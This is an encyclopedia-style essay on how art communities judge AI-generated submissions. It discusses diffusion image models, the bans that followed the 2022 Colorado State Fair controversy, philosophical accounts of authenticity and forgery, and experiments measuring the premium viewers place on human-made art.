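# Authenticity and human-made value in art communities facing AI-generated submissions

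## Art communities and the arrival of generated images

An art community is a group that shares, judges, sells or teaches art under common rules. Examples include forums, contests, art shows at fan conventions, markets where people commission artists, and gallery websites such as DeviantArt and ArtStation. Since 2022, communities of all these kinds have had to decide how to handle generated work, meaning pictures whose visible form comes mainly from a generative AI model. These models turn a typed description or a reference image into a new image. Some communities ban generated work, some allow it if it is labeled, and some treat it like any other picture.

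### What members get, and what they submit

Many members mainly want an audience. McNally's article *Fur Affinity bans artworks generated by artificial intelligence programs* covered one of the first such bans. It appeared on Flayrah, a news site for the furry fandom (fans of animal characters with human traits), where a self-taught artist commented that money mattered less than having people see and like the work. Members also come for feedback. In a report to California's attorney general, ArtStation lists comments among the main kinds of content on its site, along with projects, products for sale, blogs and profiles.

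An artist's standing is usually informal, but Newgrounds, an animation and art site that dates from 1995, has rules for it. According to Wikigrounds, a fan-written encyclopedia of the site, an artist normally needs four submissions before established members can "scout" them, or recommend their work for the Art Portal, the site's shared gallery. Moderators can withdraw scouted status if the quality of an artist's work drops, and members who scout too much poor work can lose the ability to scout.

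Artists also earn money from commissions, prints and supporters on sites such as Ko-fi. They learn from each other too. One commenter under McNally's report described how artists break a favourite artist's drawings down into basic shapes to find out how the drawings work.

The meaning of "submission" varies between art communities. On a gallery site, it is an upload that appears under the member's name in a shared feed, usually with a claim of authorship. Newgrounds requires the submitter to be "the artist and creator", and asks even a buyer who commissioned a piece and holds full publishing rights to let the artist post it. On a forum, a submission is a post in a thread or an entry in an event with its own rules. Bell Tree Forums, for example, wrote formal guidelines on how entrants in its art contests may use reference material. A contest entry goes into a named division, sometimes for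 a fee, and judges rank it against the others. At a convention show, a submission is an original or a print that takes up panel or table space another artist could have used. In a commission market, it is the finished piece delivered to a client who chose the artist based on earlier samples.

The harm done by a generated picture that passes for a drawing depends on where it appears. A gallery visitor loses a little attention, a contest entrant can lose the prize, and a client may have paid for hours of drawing that never happened.

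### How a text-to-image model makes a picture

The tools that started the dispute, including DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, used diffusion. The basic idea is to train a network to remove noise from images, then give it an image of pure noise to clean up.

Engineers begin with a very large set of captioned images, mostly from the open web. They add random speckle ("noise") to one image. A neural network, which is in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers, then uses the caption as a clue to estimate which part of the result is noise. Software compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times, at every noise level from light grain to near-total static.

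To make a new picture, the program converts the user's prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise, given the prompt. The program subtracts some of it and runs the network again on what remains. After a few dozen rounds there is a picture, with the rough layout settling early and the fine texture late. Many systems compute each estimate twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference:

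estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When *w* is greater than 1 the picture follows the prompt more closely, at some cost in variety. Different static gives a different picture, so a user can run the same prompt a hundred times and choose. (Some newer systems build the image piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence, but the user's part is the same.)

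The program can also start from a person's sketch with some noise added, rather than from pure static. The result keeps the sketch's layout and replaces its surface. The program can also be limited to a marked area, so that it fills in a background without changing the figure.

Someone who paints a figure in a great hall has to work out the pose, the perspective, the light and the look of each material, skills that take years to learn. Someone using an image model writes a sentence and picks from the results. Taste and patience still matter, but manual skill mostly doesn't, and each image takes seconds instead of hours.

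The tools of late 2026 are much better than the ones people first argued about. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) reports generation times of 3 seconds for a one-megapixel image and under 15 seconds for 16 megapixels. AlternativeTo's *FLUX 3.1 Image adds 3-second generation and mask editing* (2026) lists prices of 1.5 cents per one-megapixel image in the fast mode and 3 cents in the better one. Users can limit a change to selected pixels and supply several reference images to keep a character looking the same from one picture to the next. A sceptic commenting under McNally's report had called generators a gimmick because keeping a comic character consistent between panels was "nearly impossible", an objection that no longer holds.

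Some of these models also run outside any company's control. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model with downloadable weights (the numbers learned in training) that accepts up to ten reference images. A user who runs it at home leaves no record with a provider. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's products alone generate 4 billion images a week.

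### A ladder of AI use

Between a drawing with no AI in it and a picture straight from a prompt lie a lot of intermediate cases, and communities draw their lines at different points among them. In rough order, from least AI to most:

1. Correction. Software fixes the spelling in a comic's speech bubbles or takes the grain out of a photograph. Unvale, an art site that bans generated pictures, writing, voices and music, exempts grammar checkers. Spring Thing, a festival of text-based games, bars generated art and text but may allow grammar checking and translation case by case. Its organiser likened the event to an experimental craft fair and AI to industrial tools.
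2. Reference. The artist generates an image, looks at it, and then makes something new by hand. College Board's *AP Art and Design Portfolio Policies*, which govern an American high-school art exam, let students cite a generated image as inspiration for an original final work. Alter Sleeves' *Can i use AI generated artwork in my submissions?* takes a similar line for a shop that sells artists' designs: it pulls designs that feature AI artwork, but suggests using AI to find compositions that the artist then paints.
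3. Generated parts. A person draws the character and a model supplies the background. Vice's *Furry Fandom Site Bans All AI Art* quotes Newgrounds' guidelines from 2022, which allowed this as long as the artist noted which elements were AI.
4. A rendered sketch. The person draws a rough version by hand, and the model produces the finished lines, colour and light. ArtHelper, a site for human artists only, rules out images generated from the artist's own reference material.
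5. Full generation. The person writes a prompt, chooses among the results and perhaps retouches the winner.

A drawing with a generated background is AI-assisted work, since a person made most of it. A picture produced directly from a prompt is generated work. A sketch that a model renders into a finished picture is harder to classify, because a person supplied the idea and layout, but it also counts as generated work because nearly everything a viewer sees came from the model. "Human-made" means made without generative AI, except for any minor uses a community allows, so the same drawing can be human-made on one site but not on another.

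Thresholds for AI use differ between art programmes and communities. Renderosity's *Gallery Policies* (2021), which the site has since amended to cover generators, require members to file each image as "No AI", "Partial AI" or "Mostly AI". Eligible uploads earn 10, 5 or 3 reward points respectively. "No AI" means no AI at any stage, so a painting that took only its concept from a generated image counts as "Partial AI". A student in the College Board's programme could submit the same painting as an original work, with a citation.

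All of this ranks pictures by how much of each one the model produced, not by how much effort went into it, and the picture that started the dispute took a good deal of effort.

### The Colorado State Fair

In August 2022 Jason M. Allen, who ran a tabletop-game studio in Pueblo West, Colorado, won first prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made with Midjourney. He won $300 in the "Digital Arts/Digitally-Manipulated Photography" category, in the division for emerging (non-professional) artists. The picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows figures in classical dress in a Baroque hall, looking out through a huge round window at a bright landscape.

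Allen had only ten competitors, who entered 15 pieces between them, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. He entered three pieces at $11 each. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With Artificial Intelligence Wins at State Fair* reports that he spent about 80 hours having Midjourney produce more than 900 renderings, picking three, adjusting them in Photoshop, raising their resolution with Gigapixel and printing them on canvas. The US Copyright Office refused to register the image for lack of human authorship, and Allen later sued. His complaint put the number of prompts at 624, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artist Sues for Copyright Protection After Using 624 AI Prompts* (2024), and he has also described that figure as a minimum. At FLUX 3.1's fast rate, 900 one-megapixel renderings would now take 45 minutes of machine time and cost $13.50, though choosing and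 retouching them would still take as long as the artist wanted to spend.

Most of the evidence suggests that Allen did not deceive anyone. Roose (2022), in *An A.I.-Generated Picture Won an Art Prize. Artists Aren’t Happy*, reported that he submitted the picture under the name "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney". A spokeswoman for the state agriculture department, which oversees the fair, considered that adequate disclosure, and the category was open to any artistic practice that used digital technology in its creation or presentation. But the two judges did not know that Midjourney was an AI program, so the label did not tell them that AI had been used. Both said afterwards that they would have given Allen the prize anyway, and they told a local newspaper that they had chosen the picture for its story and spirit.

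People at the fair reacted fairly calmly. The anger came when Allen posted about his win online and the post reached Twitter, where one user called it "the death of artistry". Other artists defended Allen, arguing that a generator is no different in kind from Photoshop and that writing a good prompt takes creativity. Roose also quoted the digital artist RJ Palmer, who objected less to how easy the generators were to use than to the fact that companies had trained them on the pictures of working artists, with whom they now competed.

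### The first bans

Newgrounds banned images from Artbreeder, an earlier generator, in 2021, and by September 2022 it had extended the ban in its Art Portal to Midjourney, DALL-E and others, according to TechSpot's *AI-generated images are drawing bans from some art communities*. Fur Affinity, the furry fandom's gallery site, followed on September 5, and Inkblot, a new gallery site, on September 10. The Express Tribune's *Art communities begin banning AI-generated images* (2022) noted in mid-September that DeviantArt and ArtStation had not introduced similar bans. That December, ArtStation users filled the site's front page with protest images.

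The owners gave different reasons. Newgrounds wrote in its guideline, quoted in Gizmodo's *Banned*, that it wanted "to keep the focus on art made by people" and to avoid a flood of computer-generated pictures in the Art Portal. Members could still post such pictures on their own blogs, where they didn't crowd out other artists.

Fur Affinity banned generated images under its existing rule against work without "artistic merit", but its explanation was mainly about fairness. It stated that AI programs "sample other artists' work to create content" and that the site's goal was to support artists. Its owner, known as Dragoneer, pointed to generated pictures with what looked like artists' signatures on them. This account of the technology is imprecise. A diffusion model doesn't retrieve pictures and stitch them together, although it can reproduce images that recurred often in its training data.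 A signature-like scrawl is better evidence that many training images were signed than of which artist the model copied. The complaint about fairness still holds, because the models were trained on artists' work, generally without permission, and the results compete with those artists.

Other communities and companies gave additional reasons for banning generated images. Vice reported that r/Dune, a Reddit forum with 233,000 members, barred them as low-effort posts. That description suits most images made from a quick prompt, but it is a poor fit for Allen's, which took 80 hours. The Decoder (2022) added in a late-September update that Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, had banned generated images over copyright.

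These reasons call for different rules. A limit on uploads, such as Renderosity's eight items a day, can ease a flood of images. Neither a limit nor a label addresses unlicensed training, but using a model trained only on licensed pictures might. If a gallery exists to show art by people, as Newgrounds' does, even a rare, licensed and carefully made generated picture doesn't belong there.

### Two arguments and three responses

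The comments under McNally's report already contained both sides of the later debate. One artist claimed a drop of about 50% in views since generators appeared, but this is one person's impression and can't establish the cause. Another commenter asked what was wrong with letting people who have ideas but can't draw turn those ideas into images.

Opponents of accepting generated work argue that it erodes a community's craft and the trust between its members. Generated pictures cost almost nothing to make and compete for attention and money, so people have less reason to spend years learning to draw. Once viewers can't tell who made what, they start to doubt everyone's work, including that of artists who never used a generator.

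Opponents of exclusion argue that a generator is a tool, and that banning it in practice excludes the people who use it. Some of these people are disabled, and others lack the money or free time for years of training. Opponents say the community turns these people away because of how they made their work, even though they have something to show.

Communities have generally responded by banning generated work, requiring a label, or admitting it on the same terms as other work. The Colorado State Fair has tried the last two. In 2022 it admitted Allen's picture under its general definition of digital art. Smithsonian magazine's *Art Made With A.I. Won a State Fair Last Year* (2023) reported that a year later the fair began requiring entrants to disclose any use of an AI generator, which Allen called a "discriminatory mark". Nineteen of that year's 55 digital entries used AI, and one of them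 placed, taking third in the professional division.

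## What "authentic" and "human-made" can mean

When Jason Allen entered his picture as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", he stated its origin correctly, but many artists still thought it should not have won. Both sides could claim to be defending authenticity because the word has several meanings.

*Authenticity in Art* (Dutton, 2003) advises readers who meet the word "authentic" to ask "Authentic as opposed to what?" A fake Vermeer by the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren is still an authentic van Meegeren. According to *Authenticity in Aesthetics* (Windsor and García-Carril Puy, 2026), to call a thing authentic is to assert that it really has some feature it purports to have, and the context determines which feature matters. In art communities, that feature is usually the picture's stated origin, its sincerity, or the handwork in it.

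### Attribution, expression and handwork

Dutton used the term "nominal authenticity" for the correct identification of a work's origins, authorship or provenance. A picture has it if people are told the truth about who made it, when and how. A work has "expressive authenticity", in his terms, if it truly expresses the values and beliefs of a person or a society. When artists call a picture human-made, most of them mean that it is handwork, which is not one of Dutton's categories. Handwork means that a person made the marks, whether with a brush or with a stylus on a tablet.

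Suppose a member posts a generated castle with the label "made with Midjourney". The picture is nominally authentic because the label is true, but it was not made by hand. If the member deletes the label and files the same picture under "digital painting", it is no longer nominally authentic either. Whether a generated picture expresses anything depends on the member. Someone who spent a week getting a picture of a childhood home right may have put a good deal into it, while someone who typed "epic castle" and kept the first result has put very little into it.

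Handwork doesn't guarantee nominal authenticity or personal expression, either. A careful tracing of another artist's drawing, credited as such, has correct attribution and plenty of handwork but expresses little of the person who traced it. A disclosure rule, which admits generated work if it is labeled as generated, can therefore secure only nominal authenticity, and it won't satisfy members who want a gallery of drawings.

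### What is wrong with a forgery

Philosophers worked on these questions long before image models existed, mostly by arguing about forgery, and van Meegeren was their favourite case. Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) recounts how he set out to humiliate the critics who had dismissed his own paintings by forging a Vermeer. He used badger-hair brushes, ground his own lapis lazuli and found a way to crack the paint convincingly. When the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* in 1937, a leading authority called it Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren made over a dozen forgeries of Vermeer and other Dutch masters. One of them reached Hermann Göring, and van Meegeren confessed to having painted it only when the Dutch authorities tried him after the war for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

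Van Meegeren's confession did not change how the *Emmaus* looked, and Alfred Lessing concluded in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that the painting had lost nothing aesthetically. Lessing thought its fault was a lack of originality, since van Meegeren was repeating what Vermeer had worked out in the seventeenth century. Lessing considered originality a matter of art history, not of how good the picture is to look at. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that a buyer who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing but wouldn't want a reproduction they couldn't tell from it is confused or a snob. The Colorado judges took a similar view when they stood by Allen's prize.

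*Goodman and Cavell on fakes* considers whether two pictures can differ aesthetically if a viewer cannot tell them apart by merely looking, without special instruments. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman doubted that pictures that look the same must be aesthetically the same, because looking is a skill. If I know that one of two pictures is a forgery, I have reason to search for differences I can't yet see, and the search trains my eye. Van Meegeren's career supports this. Each forgery the experts accepted as a Vermeer became evidence for the next, so his mannerisms became part of what people took Vermeer's style to be. Some of the later forgeries now look to Dutton like poor van Meegerens and terrible Vermeers. Sherri Irvin builds on this in *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding*, arguing that an undetected forgery does more harm than philosophers had recognised, because it corrupts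 viewers' understanding of other works too.

Irvin's worry also applies to a gallery where generated pictures pass as drawings, since newcomers would form a false idea of what people can draw and how fast. Goodman's argument applies less well because it depends on a difference that a trained eye could eventually find, and there may be none as image models improve. Any objection to passing off generated work that relies on visible flaws weakens for the same reason.

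### Originals, copies and files

Goodman also distinguished arts in which copying a work can produce a forgery of it from arts in which it can't. Goodman (1976) calls a work autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Painting is autographic, but music and literature are allographic, so any accurate copy of a poem is genuine. Shusterman explains in *Goodman on the Work of Art* that the difference lies in how the work was produced. A genuine painting, sculpture or print needs the right history, such as having been painted by the right artist or printed from the right plate.

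Digital pictures fit this scheme awkwardly, because every copy of the file is as good as the first. In a workshop presentation on digital photographs, Meskin quotes the philosopher Nigel Warburton's suggestion that photographic art "could easily approach the condition of music". If that is right, nobody can forge a digital drawing by duplicating it. But an AI-generated picture of a castle posted as a painting is a new picture with a false history, not a duplicate. This kind of deception is possible in allographic arts too. Any correct performance of a sonata counts as an instance of the work, but a recording can still mislead listeners about how the pianist played.

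The other classic text is *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, written in the mid-1930s by the German critic Walter Benjamin. Benjamin held that even a perfect reproduction lacks the original's "presence in time and space", by which he meant its existence in one place, with the wear and changes of ownership that make up its history. He called the quality that withers under reproduction the work's "aura". He mourned its loss only in part, because he thought it freed art from ritual and opened it to politics.

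A drawing made on a tablet has no unique original, and neither does a generated image. Aura, which people sometimes invoke against generated images, therefore doesn't separate them from most of what artists upload. It does separate them from a drawing sold at a convention table, where the buyer can take home the one sheet of paper the artist drew on. On a gallery website, an objection to generated work has to rest on how the picture was made, and Dutton's account is the fullest attempt to explain why that matters.

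### The achievement account

Dutton imagined a listener, Smith, who is thrilled by the speed and control of a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*. Then Jones tells Smith that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Smith's enthusiasm evaporates, although the sound hasn't changed. Koestler would have to call Smith a snob. Dutton thought Smith's reaction was reasonable, for reasons that come down to four steps:

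1. A work of art is the end product of a human performance, even where, as in painting, the audience sees only the result.
2. Performances succeed or fail, and nobody can judge one without some idea of what counts as success in that kind of work.
3. What counts as success depends partly on the artist's means and limits. Part of the achievement in playing Liszt is that ten fingers produce the notes.
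4. So a person with false beliefs about how a work came about misunderstands the achievement, and anyone who causes those beliefs misrepresents it.

Dutton borrowed his example for the first step from John Dewey. Someone admires what seems to be a primitive carving, then learns that it is an accident of nature. They can still call the object "jagged" or even "graceful", but no longer "witty" or "economical", because those words are praise for a maker. His example for the third step was fifteenth-century Italian painters, who were required by convention to paint the Virgin in a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who knows this sees a pleasing harmony of colours as the solution to a problem.

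The wrong that Dutton described can occur without a false name. A pianist who announces an improvisation and then plays their own prepared piece has copied nobody, but has still misled the audience about what it is hearing.

The first step is the weakest. Dutton took it to be part of the concept of art, but anyone on Lessing's side can reply that the performance matters to historians, while viewers see only the picture. B.V.E. Hyde separates aesthetic value, which depends on what we perceive, from the full value of an artwork. Lessing can then be right about aesthetic value and Dutton about full value, which seems to me the sensible reading.

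 A contest can reward either kind of value, so its organisers still have to say which one they are judging.

None of the four steps is an objection to machines themselves. Dutton wrote that he wouldn't oppose electronic speeding-up if listeners knew about it, and he expected that they would then start admiring the engineers. The account therefore supports honest labels. To justify a ban, a community needs the further premise that it exists for the sake of one particular kind of achievement. Marathon organizers exclude bicycles on such grounds, without implying that cycling is worthless.

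### Testing the account on hard cases

Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers contain as much handwork as any painting, so handwork alone can't make a picture authentic. The achievement account explains well what is wrong with them. Van Meegeren achieved a good twentieth-century imitation of a seventeenth-century style, but viewers credited the paintings as seventeenth-century originals.

Photography challenges the idea that artistic achievement requires manual skill. The camera records the scene, and the photographer succeeds by choosing the subject, moment, light and framing well. Audiences know this, so a photograph in a photography show doesn't mislead them about how it was made, but the same print would if the photographer entered it as a photorealistic pencil drawing.

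Collage artists use parts that other people made. Viewers can usually see this, and they judge the selection and arrangement. Choosing among found pictures can be an achievement, so choosing among generated ones isn't worthless just because it consists of choosing. But a collagist also decides where each piece goes, whereas an image model produces a picture that is already arranged.

A work can be human-made without being made entirely by the named artist. Anthony Cross notes in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* that painters since the Renaissance have handed backgrounds and repetitive details to assistants, and that the American artist Jeff Koons relies on assistants entirely and describes himself as the "idea person". For many early woodcuts, one person drew the design and another cut the block. A community that prizes the submitter's own skill should object to a secret assistant about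 as strongly as to a secret image model. If it objects only to the model, it must care about something else, such as work for human artists.

The method of the American conceptual artist Sol LeWitt comes closest to prompting. He wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people carried out, and in *Paragraphs on Conceptual Art* (1967) he called the execution "a perfunctory affair". The achievement lies in the instructions, and a viewer who knows them can judge how much they determine and what they leave to the people drawing. Cross reports that Allen considered his prompt central to the work but had declined to make it public, which made it harder to judge. A prompter who wants credit on LeWitt's terms has to show the prompt. Even then, a LeWitt wall drawing is human-made in a way that a generated picture isn't, because people draw it.

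When a model renders an artist's hand sketch, the work is divided much as it is in a woodcut, where one person draws the design and another cuts it. But the cutter follows lines already drawn, while the model adds light, fabric and often a face that the sketch lacks. The artist therefore deserves credit for the pose but little of the credit for the fabric. Posting the sketch beside the finished picture lets viewers see which parts the artist drew.

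The hardest case is a picture generated by a model trained only on the artist's own drawings. This avoids the complaint about unlicensed training, and the style is the artist's, but the artist didn't draw the picture. Much like the pianist's prepared "improvisation", everything comes from the right person, yet the audience gets the wrong idea of what that person did. On the achievement account a label fixes this, though a rule that requires handwork would still exclude the picture. The case is rarer than it sounds, because in practice artists usually adapt a general model that has already learned from millions of other people's pictures.

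### Whether prompting and selecting can be an achievement

Cross asked Dutton's question, "what has the artist done", about Allen's picture, and answered that the picture is "to some degree an achievement". How great an achievement depends on what the artist was trying to do. Most people, including Allen, treat the finished image as the goal and the model as a tool or collaborator. On that view, the user deserves less credit the more the model contributes, which Cross thinks explains much of the anger. The comparison with a camera also has limits, because a photographer can in principle know exactly what a filter will do to a photograph, while a prompter can't know exactly what picture a prompt will produce.

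Other artists use a model to explore how it represents the world. For *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo had an image generator depict endangered and extinct species, and the results looked very little like the animals, despite the millions of pictures in the training data. Her achievement was setting up the inquiry, and the images are the evidence. Sofie Vlaad's *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 thesis, describes a related technique called "bias-prompting", in which artists deliberately exploit a system's biases. Vlaad argues that some generated images are art, though the popular ones are often bad art. Helliwell's *AI as an Artistic Medium* (2025) defends AI as a new medium in the way earlier writers defended photography, cinema and comics. These arguments show that artists can achieve something with a model, but not that a typical upload involves much achievement.

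Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, offers a test for individual cases. What matters, in Cao's view, is whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, and not how many steps the person performed. Cao sets four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what the model produces.
- The creator weighs those changes and doesn't just drift toward whatever the system offers. The judgment may be intuitive.
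- The changed reasons actually alter what happens next, and aren't a story the creator tells afterwards.
- The creator can reject the system's default direction and start one it didn't suggest.

Someone who types "generate a cat in boots" and gets a matching picture meets almost none of these criteria. Clicking "regenerate" fifty times may not help, because the model's default style can limit every choice. Allen's 80 hours and 900 renderings don't show whether he meets them either. That depends on why he rejected the renderings he did and whether those rejections steered the picture. Cao also distinguishes handing over execution from handing over judgment, so a person who can't paint but has a subtle eye and a great deal to express can still pass the test.

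The strongest case against treating prompters as authors comes from copyright theory. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) treats elaborate prompting as the only serious basis for a user's claim to authorship, but finds it insufficient. Even if a set of prompts were creative enough to protect, the protection would be "thin" and would cover the wording of the prompts, not the image. Choosing among generated options may also be insufficient. Chinese courts have been more willing to recognize authorship where a person's creative input was substantial. Copyright is an imperfect guide here because it depends on who determined the details of an image, and a good picture editor achieves something without determining any. But the argument establishes that the user did not determine most of what a viewer sees in a generated picture.

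The fine brushwork in an AI-generated picture may not be anyone's doing. Thomson-Jones (2026), in *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that creativity requires agency, and that generative AI models some functions of agency without having any. If so, the brushwork can't be credited to a creative machine. Vlaad (2024), in *A portrait of the artist as a young algorithm*, would share authorship of some images between the prompter and the model's developers, and suggests separate competitions for AI work.

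On balance, prompting and selecting can be an achievement, but it is an editor's or art director's kind of achievement and isn't evidence that the person can draw. Its size varies enormously, and viewers can't judge it from the picture alone. Commenting on a draft of Dutton's article, the philosopher Kendall Walton remarked that the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, and that the sped-up Liszt recording is likewise "too easy to be impressive". The same is now true of a polished surface, which anyone can generate in seconds, so whatever is impressive in a generated picture has to lie in the choices behind it.

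### What a "human-made" rule has to specify

A community that wants to admit only human-made work needs a rule its members can follow, so it has to name the steps a person must carry out. Making a picture involves finding an idea, gathering references, composing, drawing, colouring, lighting and finishing, and an artist can use a generator for any of these. The community also has to decide which materials and tools to allow. For example, a hand-cut collage of generated pictures has human arrangement but machine-made parts, and some ordinary tools now have generative features, such as enlarging an image by inventing detail.

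The rule also has to set a limit on how much AI is allowed. The share of the canvas is a poor measure, because a generated face that fills 5% of it may matter far more to viewers than a generated sky that fills half. Hours spent are a poor measure too, as Allen's case shows, and so is the number of edits. A workable limit depends on what the community judges. A figure-drawing forum can ignore a generated backdrop but not a generated hand, while members of a comics site might care most about the characters and the storytelling.

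Finally, someone has to decide doubtful cases. The artist knows the process but has a stake in the answer. Moderators and judges are more neutral, but they see only the finished picture unless they ask for sketches or layer files, and the Colorado judges didn't know what Midjourney was. Artists can usefully apply Cao's test to their own work, but a moderator can't apply it to a stranger's upload. A rule about observable steps is cruder but easier to enforce. It also needs a default for when the evidence is inconclusive, since either the artist or the community has to bear the risk of a mistake.

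Suppose a gallery adopts this rule: "The artist must draw every line and paint every colour in the submitted image. Generated images may be used as reference but not traced. Moderators decide from layer files, and if they are in doubt, the picture stays up." The rule excludes an artist's sketch that AI rendered into a finished picture, as well as images from a model trained on the artist's own drawings. It allows a painting whose composition came from a generator, as long as the artist didn't trace it. It also bans photography and collage, which the gallery probably didn't intend.

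## Why people value a picture more when they believe a person made it

Dutton thought Smith was right to lose enthusiasm for the sped-up Liszt recording, even though it sounded the same as before. Psychologists have since tested similar cases with pictures many times, and on average viewers react a little as Smith did. They rate a picture higher, and guess a higher price for it, if they believe a person made it, and this extra value is the human-made premium. Its size depends a lot on what the experimenter asks, and researchers have had more trouble finding it when people spend real money.

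### The labelling experiment

In the standard experiment, participants rate a series of pictures, each labeled as made by a person or by AI. The experimenter randomly assigns the labels for each participant, then compares the average ratings under the two labels.

Experimenters can test whether beliefs about origin affect how people value a picture by labelling it at random, so that about half the participants see it as "human" and the rest see it as "AI". The picture's strengths and weaknesses affect both average ratings equally, so any reliable gap between them comes from what people believe about its origin. Comparing real drawings with generated pictures wouldn't isolate this effect, because the two sets would also differ in subject, colour and finish. Random labelling relies on participants noticing the label and believing it. Experimenters often check whether participants noticed the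 label but assume that they believed it.

Two papers show the typical pattern. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) had 149 online participants rate 30 pictures, all made with the generator Artbreeder, so every "human" label was false. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports six experiments with a total of 2,965 people. The first had 119 participants and used 28 pictures, half lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half generated in the same styles.

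The table gives the advantage of the "human" label as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the average ratings divided by a measure of how much individual ratings vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The two teams seem to have measured the variation differently, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

| What participants rated | Bellaiche and colleagues | Horton and colleagues |
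|---|---|---|
| Brightness | – | 0.21 |
| Colourfulness | – | 0.30 |
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | – |
| Profundity | 0.47 | – |
| Skill | – | 0.48 |
| Worth or expense | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The label had little effect on how much people liked a picture, but a larger effect on how skilful or valuable they thought it was. Even the effect on how expensive they thought it was was modest in raw terms, at 0.45 points on a seven-point scale.

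Part of the labels' effect also depends on showing people both labels, which invites them to compare. When Horton and colleagues showed each of 415 new participants pictures under only one labeling condition (all labeled AI, all unlabeled, or an unspecified mixture), the AI label still lowered ratings of expense and skill, but the differences in colourfulness and complexity disappeared. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues got conflicting results from a rating-scale experiment and a forced-choice experiment, and the preference for human art emerged when people had to choose.

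In one experiment by Horton's team, 789 participants valued the same painting at about $148 when it was labeled as human-made, guessing it had taken 36 hours, and at $112 when it was labeled as AI-made, guessing 18 hours. In the last experiment, the AI label cut the estimated value by 62%. A picture described as a collaboration between an artist and an AI program fell between the two, which suggests that AI-assisted work loses only part of the premium.

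### When nobody supplies a label

Most pictures online have no reliable label, so viewers guess whether a person made them. In *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias toward AI-generated artworks*, Grassini and Koivisto (2024) asked 201 people to rate unlabeled pictures from 0 to 100 and judge how likely each was to be AI-made. Participants preferred the generated pictures by a wide margin, 59.2 to 47.3 (*d* = 1.48). They couldn't tell which pictures were generated, but they liked a picture less when they suspected more strongly that it was AI-made.

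The two psychologists warn that the large preference for generated pictures may be specific to that set of images. The link between suspicion and dislike could also run in either direction, because nobody assigned the beliefs at random. People may have rated pictures lower because they suspected AI, or suspected AI because they disliked the pictures.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, give good reason to take the second possibility seriously. They analysed a public test from late 2024 in which 11,123 blog readers judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named a favourite. People called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other respondents called those same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22 percentage points after adjusting for differences between people and pictures, and it was positive for all 50 pictures, including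 the generated ones. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call one explanation the "beauty-is-human" inference, in which people reason that if a picture moves them, someone must have meant something by it.

People in this test picked their favourite last, so they may have chosen from pictures they already thought were human-made. To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before judging who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point quality scale was associated with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of judging the poem human-written. Stating a belief first therefore can't be the only cause of the link, but readers could have privately suspected who wrote a poem before rating it.

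The respondents most hostile to AI art still chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those most favourable to it. In every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-generated favourite that they believed a person had made. A stated dislike of AI art is therefore a weak predictor of which unlabelled pictures someone will enjoy.

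### Replications and real money

The labelling results have held up on average, but they vary widely. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, pooled experiments published between 2017 and 2024. Telling people that AI was involved in a work had a small negative effect on their emotional response and liking (27 studies), a moderate one on their judgments of meaning, creativity and skill (26 studies), and a small one on perceived qualities such as colour (only six studies). According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, older participants showed more bias than younger ones, and online experiments found more bias than laboratory or gallery experiments did. De Rooij takes the variation as a sign that resistance to AI art may fade, as resistance to photography did. Age differences at one moment can't establish that, since today's young viewers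 may change their minds as they get older.

Participants gave all these ratings without having to spend any money, and surveys have the same weakness. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay anything.

In experiments with real stakes, people have so far been as willing to spend money and effort on work labeled as AI-made as on work labeled as human-made. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story, labeled as written by a human or by AI, and measured how much money and work they would give to read the rest. Readers rated the AI-labeled story lower, as usual, but they spent as long reading it and would pay and work as much for the ending. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

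In *Valuing AI Art*, the economists Lane, Pickard and Walker (2024) planned auctions of art prints, using pictures whose origin people couldn't guess. The resulting paper is titled "No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production". With only 60 bidders planned per group, the design could reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, but could easily miss a smaller premium.

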